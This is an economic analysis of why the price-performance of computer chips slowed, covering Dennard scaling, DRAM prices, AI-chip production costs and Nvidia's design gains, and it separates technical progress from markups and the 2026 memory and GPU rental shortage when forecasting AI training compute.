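Until about 2004, each new node made transistors faster as well as cheaper. The engineer Robert Dennard had explained why this was possible without overheating the chip. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock rate.

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of their old values. Capacitance (the charge the transistor must move per volt) also falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and the clock rate can rise to 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. The product of these three is 0.49, so each transistor uses about half the power. It also takes up about half the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

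This works only while the voltage keeps falling. At low voltages, transistors leak current when they should be off, and by the early 2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further. If the voltage stays the same, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. Intel's clock rates stalled around 2003–2004, and for years afterwards its fastest processors ran at no more than 4 GHz.

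If performance is proportional to the number of transistors times their clock rate, a node that halves the cost of a transistor and raises the clock rate by 43% gives 2.86 times the performance per dollar.

| Assumption | Tenfold time |
|---|---|
| Cost halves and speed rises 43% every two years | 4.4 years |
| Cost halves every two years, speed stays flat | 6.6 years |
| Cost falls as in Intel's 2012 figures (90 to 22 nm), speed stays flat | 8.7 years |
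| Cost falls as in Intel's 2015 figures, speed stays flat | 12.5 years |

The first row is close to AI Impacts' 25-year baseline of four years, and the last is close to the PassMark rate of 12 years. The match is partly luck, since performance does not rise exactly in proportion to transistors and clock rate, and Intel did not make the GPUs in the PassMark data. But the comparison shows that the end of rising clock rates and the slower fall in transistor costs are together large enough to explain the slowdown.

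Flamm's benchmark results for Intel desktop processors show the same trend in performance, without reference to price.

| Period | Integer performance, yearly gain | Floating-point performance, yearly gain | Tenfold time, integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 5.0 years |
| 2000–2004 | about 33% | about 33% | 8.1 years |
| 2005–2016 | 17% | 25% | 15 years |

These rates come from three versions of the SPEC tests, one for each period. Flamm found that scores on the 2000 version grew at nearly the same rate after 2004 as before, as did scores on the 2006 version after 2012. Most of the slowdown appears where one version replaces another, as it would if the newer tests were harder to speed up. The table is therefore poor evidence of when the slowdown happened, and may overstate its size.

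Clock rates are better evidence for the date because a gigahertz means the same in every year. Coyle and Hampton's linked SPEC series also avoids this problem. It still shows growth in single-task speed slowing around 2005, but the total work a processor can do in a given time keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2015.

The ten-year difference reflects how chipmakers responded. Transistors were still getting cheaper after 2004, so Intel and others used them to put several cores on each chip. A program benefits only if it can split its work between the cores. Under Amdahl's law, a program that can split a share p of its work across n cores speeds up by a factor of

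1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ n).

If 90% of a program's work can be split among cores, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Graphics and AI programs can split almost all their work, so the end of rising clock rates affected them less. Heat still limits their speed, because a chip may be unable to run all its circuits at full speed at once.

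### Memory as a test

Computer memory avoids most of the problems of measuring performance. A bit held the same amount of information in 1980 as in 2016, so prices can be compared without converting between benchmarks or number formats. The table shows prices for DRAM, the main working memory of a computer. Flamm's figures to 1999 come from worldwide average sales prices, and the later ones from South Korean export prices.

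| Period | Yearly change in DRAM price | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | −46% | 3.8 years |
| 1980–1985 | −43% | 4.0 years |
| 1985–1990 | −25% | 8.1 years |
| 1990–1995 | −17% | 12 years |
| 1995–1999 | −46% | 3.7 years |
| 1999–2005 | −29% | 6.7 years |
| 2005–2011 | −38% | 4.8 years |
| 2011–2016 | +2% | none: the price rose |

Memory prices swing widely, and a five-year period that starts in a glut and ends in a shortage would make progress look slower than it was. But to turn a steady fall of 38% a year into the rise recorded for 2011–2016, such swings would have to inflate the ratio of the final price to the first by a factor of 12. Even to hide a fall of 20% a year, they would have to inflate it by a factor of 3.4.

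Other indexes show a milder slowdown. From 2005 to 2011, South Korea's producer price index for DRAM and its export price index for flash memory both fell by about 30% a year. From 2011 to 2016, the DRAM index fell by 1% a year and the flash index by 13% a year.

A bit of memory is the same unit every year, but its price includes a profit margin that can change. Flamm attributes the slow decline in DRAM prices from 1985 to 1995 to trade disputes, and prices fell quickly again once those had passed. By 2011, three companies made 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM, which may have let them keep more of any cost savings as profit.

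Micron, one of the three main DRAM makers, provided separate evidence of a technical slowdown. It repeatedly told investors that the limits of shrinking memory cells were slowing progress in DRAM, and it planned to stop shrinking flash cells at 16 nm and stack them in layers instead. Memory prices therefore support a real slowdown after 2011, but they can't show how much of it came from manufacturing.

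### Wafer prices and density in 2026

Outsiders know less about costs at today's nodes than about prices. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) puts a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000 and gives two conflicting reports of the price at 2 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* reports a 15% gain in transistor density. Dividing the ratio of 2 nm to 3 nm wafer prices by the ratio of their densities gives the change in the price a designer pays per transistor.

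| Reported price of a 2 nm wafer | Compared with 3 nm | Price per transistor compared with 3 nm |
|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 10% more | 4% less |
| $24,000 | 20% more | 4% more |
| $30,000 | 50% more | 30% more |

Design & Reuse, in reporting the 50% figure, concludes that manufacturing costs are now rising faster than density can offset. With the lower price increases, the higher cost and higher density roughly cancel out. Under the old pattern, the last column would have shown "50% less".

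TSMC's plans suggest that density will keep growing slowly. Its A14 node, which TSMC (2025) plans to put into production in 2028, should fit over 20% more logic than the 2 nm node into the same area. A13 is due a year later and takes up 6% less area than A14, according to TSMC (2026). Together they would raise density by about 28% between late 2025 and 2029. At the old pace of doubling every two years, density would quadruple in that time.

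Wafers are getting more expensive, even at older nodes. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports increases of roughly 5% to 10% in 2026 on 7 nm and newer nodes. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports plans for another 5% to 10% on advanced nodes in 2027, plus a further 10% to 15% for customers who want extra capacity for high-performance chips. Taiwanese chip designers have received notices of increases for early 2027, which may reach 20% according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

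These increases are weak evidence about technology. According to Culpium's sources, TSMC managers told sales staff to find ways to charge more after seeing what memory makers were earning. The check for recent nodes therefore now depends partly on pricing, and density figures are firmer evidence.

### What it costs to make an AI chip

Logic transistors now account for only a small share of the cost of making an AI chip. *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* (Epoch AI) breaks the cost down as follows.

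| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in faulty packages | about $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Other components, assembly and testing | about $500 |

HBM is stacked DRAM placed next to the processor so that data can move quickly between them. Packaging joins the memory to the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

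The die cost estimate is easy to check. Epoch AI assumes a wafer costs $17,000, each die measures about 800 square millimetres, and about 60% of dies work. Roughly 64 dies fit on a 300 mm wafer, so about 38 work, and each working die costs around $440. The memory estimate assumes 192 gigabytes at about $15 per gigabyte. The estimate for faulty packages is much less certain, ranging from $420 to $1,700.

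If the dies cost half as much, the B200 would cost only about 9% less to make, including the saving on dies lost in faulty packages. A 10% rise in wafer prices would add less than 2% to the cost. Design also adds little per chip because so many are sold. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimates that designing a GPU takes 3,000 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that comes to $900 million, or about $190 for each of the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

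Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic stayed at about 13% to 14%. The estimates are uncertain, but memory still made up more than half of the total by the end of 2025 when every cost was set to the end of its range that minimises memory's share.

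For AI hardware, the slower fall in the cost per bit of memory may therefore matter more than the slower fall in the cost per logic transistor. Memory makers raised prices steeply in 2026, and TSMC was considering raising its packaging prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

### How AI chips improve without cheaper transistors

Despite all this, the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, by Epoch AI's measure. Dally explained where such gains come from in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The speed of Nvidia's fastest chip rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years, from 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 to about 20,000 trillion. Dally gives four of the factors below, and the fifth, for complex instructions, is the part of the gain those four don't account for.

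| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number (FP32 to a 4-bit format) | 32 |
| More complex instructions | about 13 |
| Better manufacturing (28 nm to 4 nm) | 3 |
| Skipping zeros in sparse matrices | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 |

Dally measured manufacturing's contribution by performance per watt. He says the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers more important than the node names, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, while the names suggest a factor of seven.

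A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits in each cuts the energy for a multiplication to about a quarter.

Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. In Dally's example, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers, but only 1.5 to do a single multiply-and-add. The V100's matrix instruction does 64 multiplications and 64 additions at once, using about 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. Counting multiplications and additions separately, energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14.

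*Defying Moore* separates manufacturing from design in another way, by estimating how much faster the same design would run at a smaller node. It divides a program's running time into work limited by computation, work limited by memory bandwidth, and work limited by delays:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share₁ ÷ speedup₁ + share₂ ÷ speedup₂ + share₃ ÷ speedup₃)

For a typical language model, the study attributes 64% of running time to computation, 26% to memory bandwidth and 10% to delays. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the computation 14.5 times as fast but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. If delays shrink by a factor of about 2.6, overall performance rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6), or about 2.9. The study estimates that a 3 nm wafer costs 2.62 times as much as a 12 nm wafer, so for dies of the same size and similar yields, performance per dollar of logic silicon rises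 by only about 11%.

The model seems reasonably accurate. It predicted that the A100 would run one language model 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and the measured figure was 2.1. The study also argues that a 12 nm chip designed specifically for AI could outperform both the A100, made at 7 nm, and the H100, made at 5 nm. That result comes from modelling a proposed design, so it suggests such a chip may be possible but doesn't show that a company could sell one.

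### Whether the gains can continue

Several of the gains in Dally's list are hard to repeat. For example, overhead now accounts for only about 11% of the energy used by Nvidia's matrix instructions, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.12, compared with the factor of 13 already gained.

Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4, which leaves at most two more halvings. Dally once told The Next Platform that he did not expect formats to go much below 4 bits, because accuracy starts to suffer. Better encoding may extend this limit a little. According to Dally, the NVFP4 format already achieves about the accuracy of ordinary 6-bit formats, and storing numbers as logarithms would reduce the largest relative error from 13% to 9%.

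Larger packages will make individual chips faster, but buyers will pay for the extra silicon. TSMC plans a package for 2028 that holds about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory. If the price per die stays the same, ten dies give no more performance per dollar than one.

Nvidia's most recent gains already look different from its earlier ones. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) has an earlier version of Dally's list, which ends with the H100 and a thousandfold gain. In that version, number formats account for a factor of 16, complex instructions for 12.5 and manufacturing for 2.5. Blackwell is five times as fast as the H100. Using half as many bits and twice as many dies accounts for a factor of four, and everything else for only 1.25.

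This helps explain why performance per dollar jumped when buyers switched to Blackwell. In Epoch AI's data, a GB200 offers 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Epoch AI weights operations by their bits, so the shorter format alone adds nothing, and the performance of each die rose by about 25%. The rest of the gain, a factor of about 1.4, came from a lower price per die.

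## Separating technical progress from shortages and profit margins

Nvidia can lower the price of a die without changing how it designs or makes the chip, and sellers can likewise raise prices in a shortage. When they do, buyers get less computing for their money, so the slowdown is real for them even if the technology improves as fast as before. Checking the records for errors won't reveal the cause, because the prices are correct. The analyst has to find out how much of the price is production cost and how much is profit.

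### Price as production cost times markup

The price of any chip is

price = production cost × markup.

A chip that costs $100 to make and sells for $400 has a markup of 4. Its profit margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is 75%. In orders of magnitude a year,

growth in price-performance = growth in performance per dollar of production cost − growth in markup.

Suppose engineers double the performance they get from a dollar of production cost. If the markup stays at 4, price-performance also doubles. If the markup rises to 8, buyers gain nothing, and if it falls to 2, price-performance quadruples.

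Markups can't fall forever, because a company that sells below cost eventually runs out of money. Going from a markup of 4 to selling at cost would give buyers a one-time gain of 0.6 orders of magnitude. Spread over five years, that adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, which is more than the whole PassMark rate, but spread over 25 years it adds only 0.024.

Production cost and profit are hard to separate because one company's cost includes its suppliers' profit. Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 for making a B200 includes $2,900 for memory, at about $15 per gigabyte. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, an analyst at Counterpoint Research sees the newest high-bandwidth memory heading towards $4 per gigabit, or $32 per gigabyte. At that price, the B200's 192 gigabytes would cost about $6,100, raising the cost of making the chip by about half. Nvidia's accounts would show a higher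 production cost even if the entire increase were profit for the memory makers. Ideally, "production cost" in the formula would exclude profits throughout the supply chain, but outsiders can only estimate them.

### Intel's shrinking margins in the 1990s

Falling markups contributed to the fast progress of the 1990s. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, studied Intel's microprocessors from 1993 to 1999. Her estimates of each chip's price, sales and production costs came from MicroDesign Resources, a firm that tracked the industry. The production costs include labour, materials and equipment depreciation, but not design or research.

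One Pentium chip came out at $1,000 in early 1994. By the end of that year it sold for $800 and cost about $53 to make. Intel's chips typically started at $600 to $1,000 and ended below $100, while MicroDesign Resources thought production costs barely changed after the first months. On those figures, nearly all of the fall in a chip's price over its life came from a shrinking markup. The official index later stalled because these price cuts disappeared.

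Aizcorbe could not simply build a matched-model index of costs. The data had one cost figure per chip, so such an index would never have moved. She took an indirect route:

1. Calculate a matched-model price index, weighted by sales.
2. Subtract its change from the change in the average price of all chips on sale. The difference is an estimate of how much quality improved.
3. Subtract that quality improvement from the change in average production cost. The result is an index of the cost of making a chip of a given quality.

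On average, the price index fell by 24.4% a quarter while the average price fell by only 0.5%, so quality improved by 23.9% a quarter. The average cost of making a chip rose by about 3.1% a quarter, and subtracting this from the quality improvement gives a 20.8% fall in the cost-based index. Shrinking markups account for the remaining 3.6 percentage points, or about 15% of the fall in the price index, although Aizcorbe describes the share as "about a tenth".

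| Year | Intel's margin | Price index | Cost-based index | Effect of markups, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 88% | −7.4% | −0.5% | −6.9 |
| 1994 | 86% | −14.4% | −16.8% | +2.4 |
| 1995 | 82% | −26.9% | −21.7% | −5.3 |
| 1996 | 77% | −22.8% | −24.4% | +1.6 |
| 1997 | 76% | −27.1% | −26.0% | −1.1 |
| 1998 | 72% | −37.7% | −25.7% | −11.9 |
| 1999 | 73% | −30.2% | −25.2% | −5.0 |

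The ratio of Intel's microprocessor revenue to production cost fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.7 in 1999, or by 0.06 orders of magnitude a year. This agrees well with 3.6 points a quarter if her percentages are changes in logarithms, as her formulas suggest. Figures for single years are less reliable. In 1996, Intel's margin fell by five points, but the last column shows markups rising, probably because her method averages prices and costs across chips without weighting them by the number sold.

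The result also depends on which costs are included. Aizcorbe notes that Steve Oliner and Dan Sichel, who included design and research and looked at all of Intel's businesses, found that the company's markup rose slightly between the early and late 1990s. Her narrower definition of cost suits a comparison with manufacturing costs, but it counts the money Intel spent on designing better chips as profit.

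Falling markups explain little of why chip prices fell faster after 1995. The price index fell 17.1% a quarter in 1993–95, of which falling markups contributed 2.9 percentage points, and 29.4% a quarter in 1996–99, of which they contributed 4.1.

Falling markups do make the late 1990s a misleadingly fast baseline. On the official index, removing Aizcorbe's estimate of their effect for 1996–99 lengthens the time for a tenfold gain in those years from 3.3 years to about 4.3. The effect on AI Impacts' 25-year baseline is much smaller, because a single 2.3-fold fall in markups adds only 0.014 orders of magnitude a year over that period. Without it, the baseline would be a tenfold gain every 4.2 years instead of every four. Even this correction is too large, because the processor is only part of the price of a computer.

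### Memory and servers in 2026

In 2026 prices moved sharply the other way. TechRadar reports Counterpoint's figures for DRAM in the third quarter: revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, at just under $200 billion, while shipments measured in bits rose by about 4%. Since revenue is price times quantity, the price per bit changed by a factor of

4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5.

That is a rise of about 350%, assuming the shipment figure also compares with a year earlier. Contract prices support an increase of this size. A common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, 5.5 times as much. TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026) describes charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire in which the price per unit of memory is back at its 2007 level.

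Memory-making technology did not get worse in 2026. Factories shipped slightly more bits than before, and it is hard to see how their costs could have risen 4.5-fold. Samsung, which took 38% of DRAM revenue, reported a record quarterly operating profit of roughly $80 billion. That figure can't give a margin for DRAM alone, because it exceeds Samsung's entire DRAM revenue of about $76 billion and so must include profit from other businesses. But record profits are what one would expect if most of the price increase was markup.

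Server makers passed the higher prices on. According to *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则* (刘, 2026), Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro reportedly asked some customers for 25% to 45% more on orders signed months earlier. XTX Markets, a British trading firm, had agreed to buy 1,680 GPU servers from Dell for about $549 million and had paid another $5 million to fix the price. Dell then asked for $62–70 million more, an increase of 11% to 13%. XTX went to court in Ireland, where a hearing is due in December.

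Dell's standard terms, dated 13 November 2026, let the company change the price of an order after accepting it and before shipping it, unless the customer has a separate agreement. An analyst who recorded the price on a signed contract could therefore miss a large increase.

The Financial Times attributed most of the price rises to memory, according to ICTjournal's *Serveurs IA* (2026). The differences between products fit that explanation. *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices* (Faisal, 2026) cites the newspaper's figure of at least 20% to 30% for GPU servers, while *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that memory-heavy CPU machines tripled in cost. HPE has said that memory and flash storage already make up more than half the cost of materials in a conventional server. Much of the price of a GPU server goes to Nvidia, so the same rise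 in memory prices increases the total by a smaller percentage.

Epoch AI's series ends before any of these increases.

### The price of an identical chip

The simplest way to detect a shortage is to follow one product's price over time. An H200, the successor to the H100, does as many operations per second in November as in September, so a rise in its price can't come from slower technical progress.

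Ornn's index of completed rentals put the H200 at $4.56 an hour on 7 September, as 정 reported. In late November the market rate was $6.53, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That 43% rise in 11 weeks reduced renters' price-performance by 0.16 orders of magnitude, equal to nearly two years of progress at the PassMark rate. Electricity can't explain the rise, because even a GB300, which draws up to 1,400 watts, uses only about 14 cents of power an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

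Ornn's rate for the newer B200 also rose, from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller increase, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

A rise in the price of an identical chip points to a shortage or higher running costs, but a fall is harder to interpret because it could have several causes. Old chips normally lose value because new ones offer more for the money. If new chips improve by 49% a year, an old chip's rent has to fall by about a third a year to stay competitive. Even a flat rent can therefore signal growing scarcity.

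Some chip rents fell in late November. SpaceX, which rents out large numbers of Nvidia chips, had cut its prices for small clusters of Blackwell chips by up to about 35%, and Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Parekh puts the price for small clusters at about $15 to $15.50 an hour before the cut and $10 to $12 after, roughly what the largest customers already paid. Small customers had been paying extra to get chips at all, and most of that premium disappeared.

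Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the company's average GPU rental price was rising. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said that deployments of up to roughly 5,000 GPUs had become cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters had become more expensive. Both accounts could be true if large clusters make up most of SpaceX's business.

Other rental prices moved in both directions. In the week to 28 November, the B200's price rose 4.7% and the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 and H200 prices also rose. SpaceX's cuts alone are weak evidence of a general fall because they are cuts to asking prices, which can differ a good deal from what renters pay.

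### Chips bought at cost

Comparing Nvidia's chips with those that Google and Amazon get at cost shows how much of a price difference comes from markup. The table converts Epoch AI's relative figures into bit-operations per second per dollar (each operation weighted by its number of bits, as in TPP). The last row divides the B200's TPP by its estimated production cost.

| Chip | Kind of price | Trillion bit-operations per second per dollar |
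|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Sale price | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | Sale price | 1.1 |
| Nvidia GB300 | Sale price | 1.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Cost to Amazon | 2.7 |
| Google TPU v6e | Cost to Google | 3.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | Estimated production cost | 5.6 |

Nvidia's chips look like much worse value than Google's at sale prices, but the B200 looks better than the TPU v6e at production cost. Buyers of the GB200, which contains the same kind of GPU as the B200, pay about five times as much for a given amount of performance as it costs Nvidia to make. The last two rows aren't strictly comparable, because Google's figure includes its manufacturing partner's profit and the B200's production cost excludes design. Still, most of Google's advantage over Nvidia's customers seems to come from avoiding Nvidia's markup.

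These are differences in level, so testing for a slowdown would require fitting one trend to chips priced at cost and another to chips sold at a markup. If price-performance kept improving at cost but stalled at sale prices, rising markups would be the likely cause. Epoch AI's published table separately lists only one generation of Google's chips and one of Amazon's, which is too few for a trend. Better data may come soon. According to Epoch AI, Google and its partner Broadcom have started selling TPUs to other companies, so the same chip will have both an internal cost and a sale price.

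### Computing per unit of silicon

An analyst can also leave prices out of the measure of progress:

performance per dollar = performance per square millimetre × square millimetres per dollar.

Performance per square millimetre depends on manufacturing and design. The amount of silicon a dollar buys depends on wafer costs and the seller's markup.

Over the roughly two years between the H100 and the GB200, performance per square millimetre grew by about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year. Performance per dollar grew faster, by 0.12 a year, because the price per die also fell. Pricing therefore made technical progress look faster than it was, whereas in 2026 it made progress in memory look slower.

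The measure has two weaknesses. A square millimetre costs more to make at a newer node, so higher wafer costs offset part of the gain in performance per square millimetre. The measure also ignores high-bandwidth memory.

### What happens when new capacity arrives

If a shortage caused the price rises, prices should fall once factories and data centres catch up with demand. In a June forecast reproduced by Parekh, JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027.

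Long contracts indicate what buyers and sellers expect of future prices. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly revenue from a megawatt of AI computing under different contracts. The cloud company CoreWeave earns about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, while other providers earn $9.7–18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building a megawatt costs $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years. Short contracts therefore pay at least 3.5 times the yearly building cost, and five-year contracts at most about 2.2 times. Some of the gap may come from different signing dates and the discount customers usually get for a longer commitment, but its size suggests that much of the short-term price is a premium that few people expect to last for five years.

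SpaceX's plans for Anthropic's H200s suggest the same thing. It is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate at the time. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups may have rented more servers than they can use.

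Memory prices may take longer to fall. TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to rise by another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. TechSpot reports that SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year yet and demand to exceed supply even after 2030. His company profits from high prices, but almost nobody in the supply chain forecasts a fall.

Falling prices alone would not show that a shortage had ended, since weaker demand would also lower prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that businesses' spending on AI has slowed sharply even as their usage has surged. The prices they pay for AI models' output fell in 2026, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war, while GPU rents rose. This is another change in markups, and an analyst who used the falling price of AI output to measure hardware progress would get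 2026 wrong.

A better test is whether prices return to the pre-shortage trend. If they do, the technology kept improving during the shortage. If suppliers' margins return to normal but price-performance stays well below the old trend, technical progress probably slowed. The price of DRAM, for example, fell quickly again after the trade disputes of 1985–95, which shows that prices can stay high for a decade for reasons that have little to do with engineering.

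### Whether a long shortage counts as a slowdown

For someone forecasting how much computing AI companies can afford for training, there is a good case that it does. Companies pay market prices, and a training run in 2028 gets no benefit from chips that would have been cheap in a calmer market. If prices are k times what the technology would allow, buyers reach any given level of price-performance later by

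log₁₀(k) ÷ growth rate in orders of magnitude a year.

A doubling of prices cancels out 1.7 years of progress at Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year, or 3.6 years at the PassMark rate. If the shortage lasts past 2030, a 2030 forecast that leaves it out will be too optimistic.

A shortage also breaks an assumption behind many forecasts, which multiply a company's budget by price-performance as if the two were independent. When supply can't grow quickly, higher budgets mostly raise prices. In the third quarter of 2026, buyers together spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM as a year earlier and received 4% more. Forecasts of total training computation for the next few years should start from how many chips and how much memory factories can make, and use spending mainly to estimate who gets them.

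The case against counting a markup is just as strong over longer periods, because a markup changes the level of prices and can't keep changing it at the same rate for decades. Suppose a shortage doubles prices over two years, which lowers measured growth in price-performance by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Someone who extended that slower growth for ten more years would underestimate price-performance by a factor of about 32 even if the doubling were permanent, and by a factor of about 64 if the shortage ended and the doubling was reversed.

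The effect also differs between companies, so one price series can't describe what they all pay. Google pays close to production cost for its TPUs, although it still has to buy memory. A laboratory with a five-year contract keeps its old rate until the contract ends, while a start-up that rents by the month pays the full premium.

A forecaster can handle this by making separate assumptions about long-run growth and the current markup. The growth rate should come from performance per dollar of production cost, as far as anyone can estimate it. The forecaster can then add the markup as a temporary price increase, with an explicit guess about when it will end. That guess may matter more than the growth rate for a training run in 2027, but it hardly matters for one in 2045 unless high markups become permanent.
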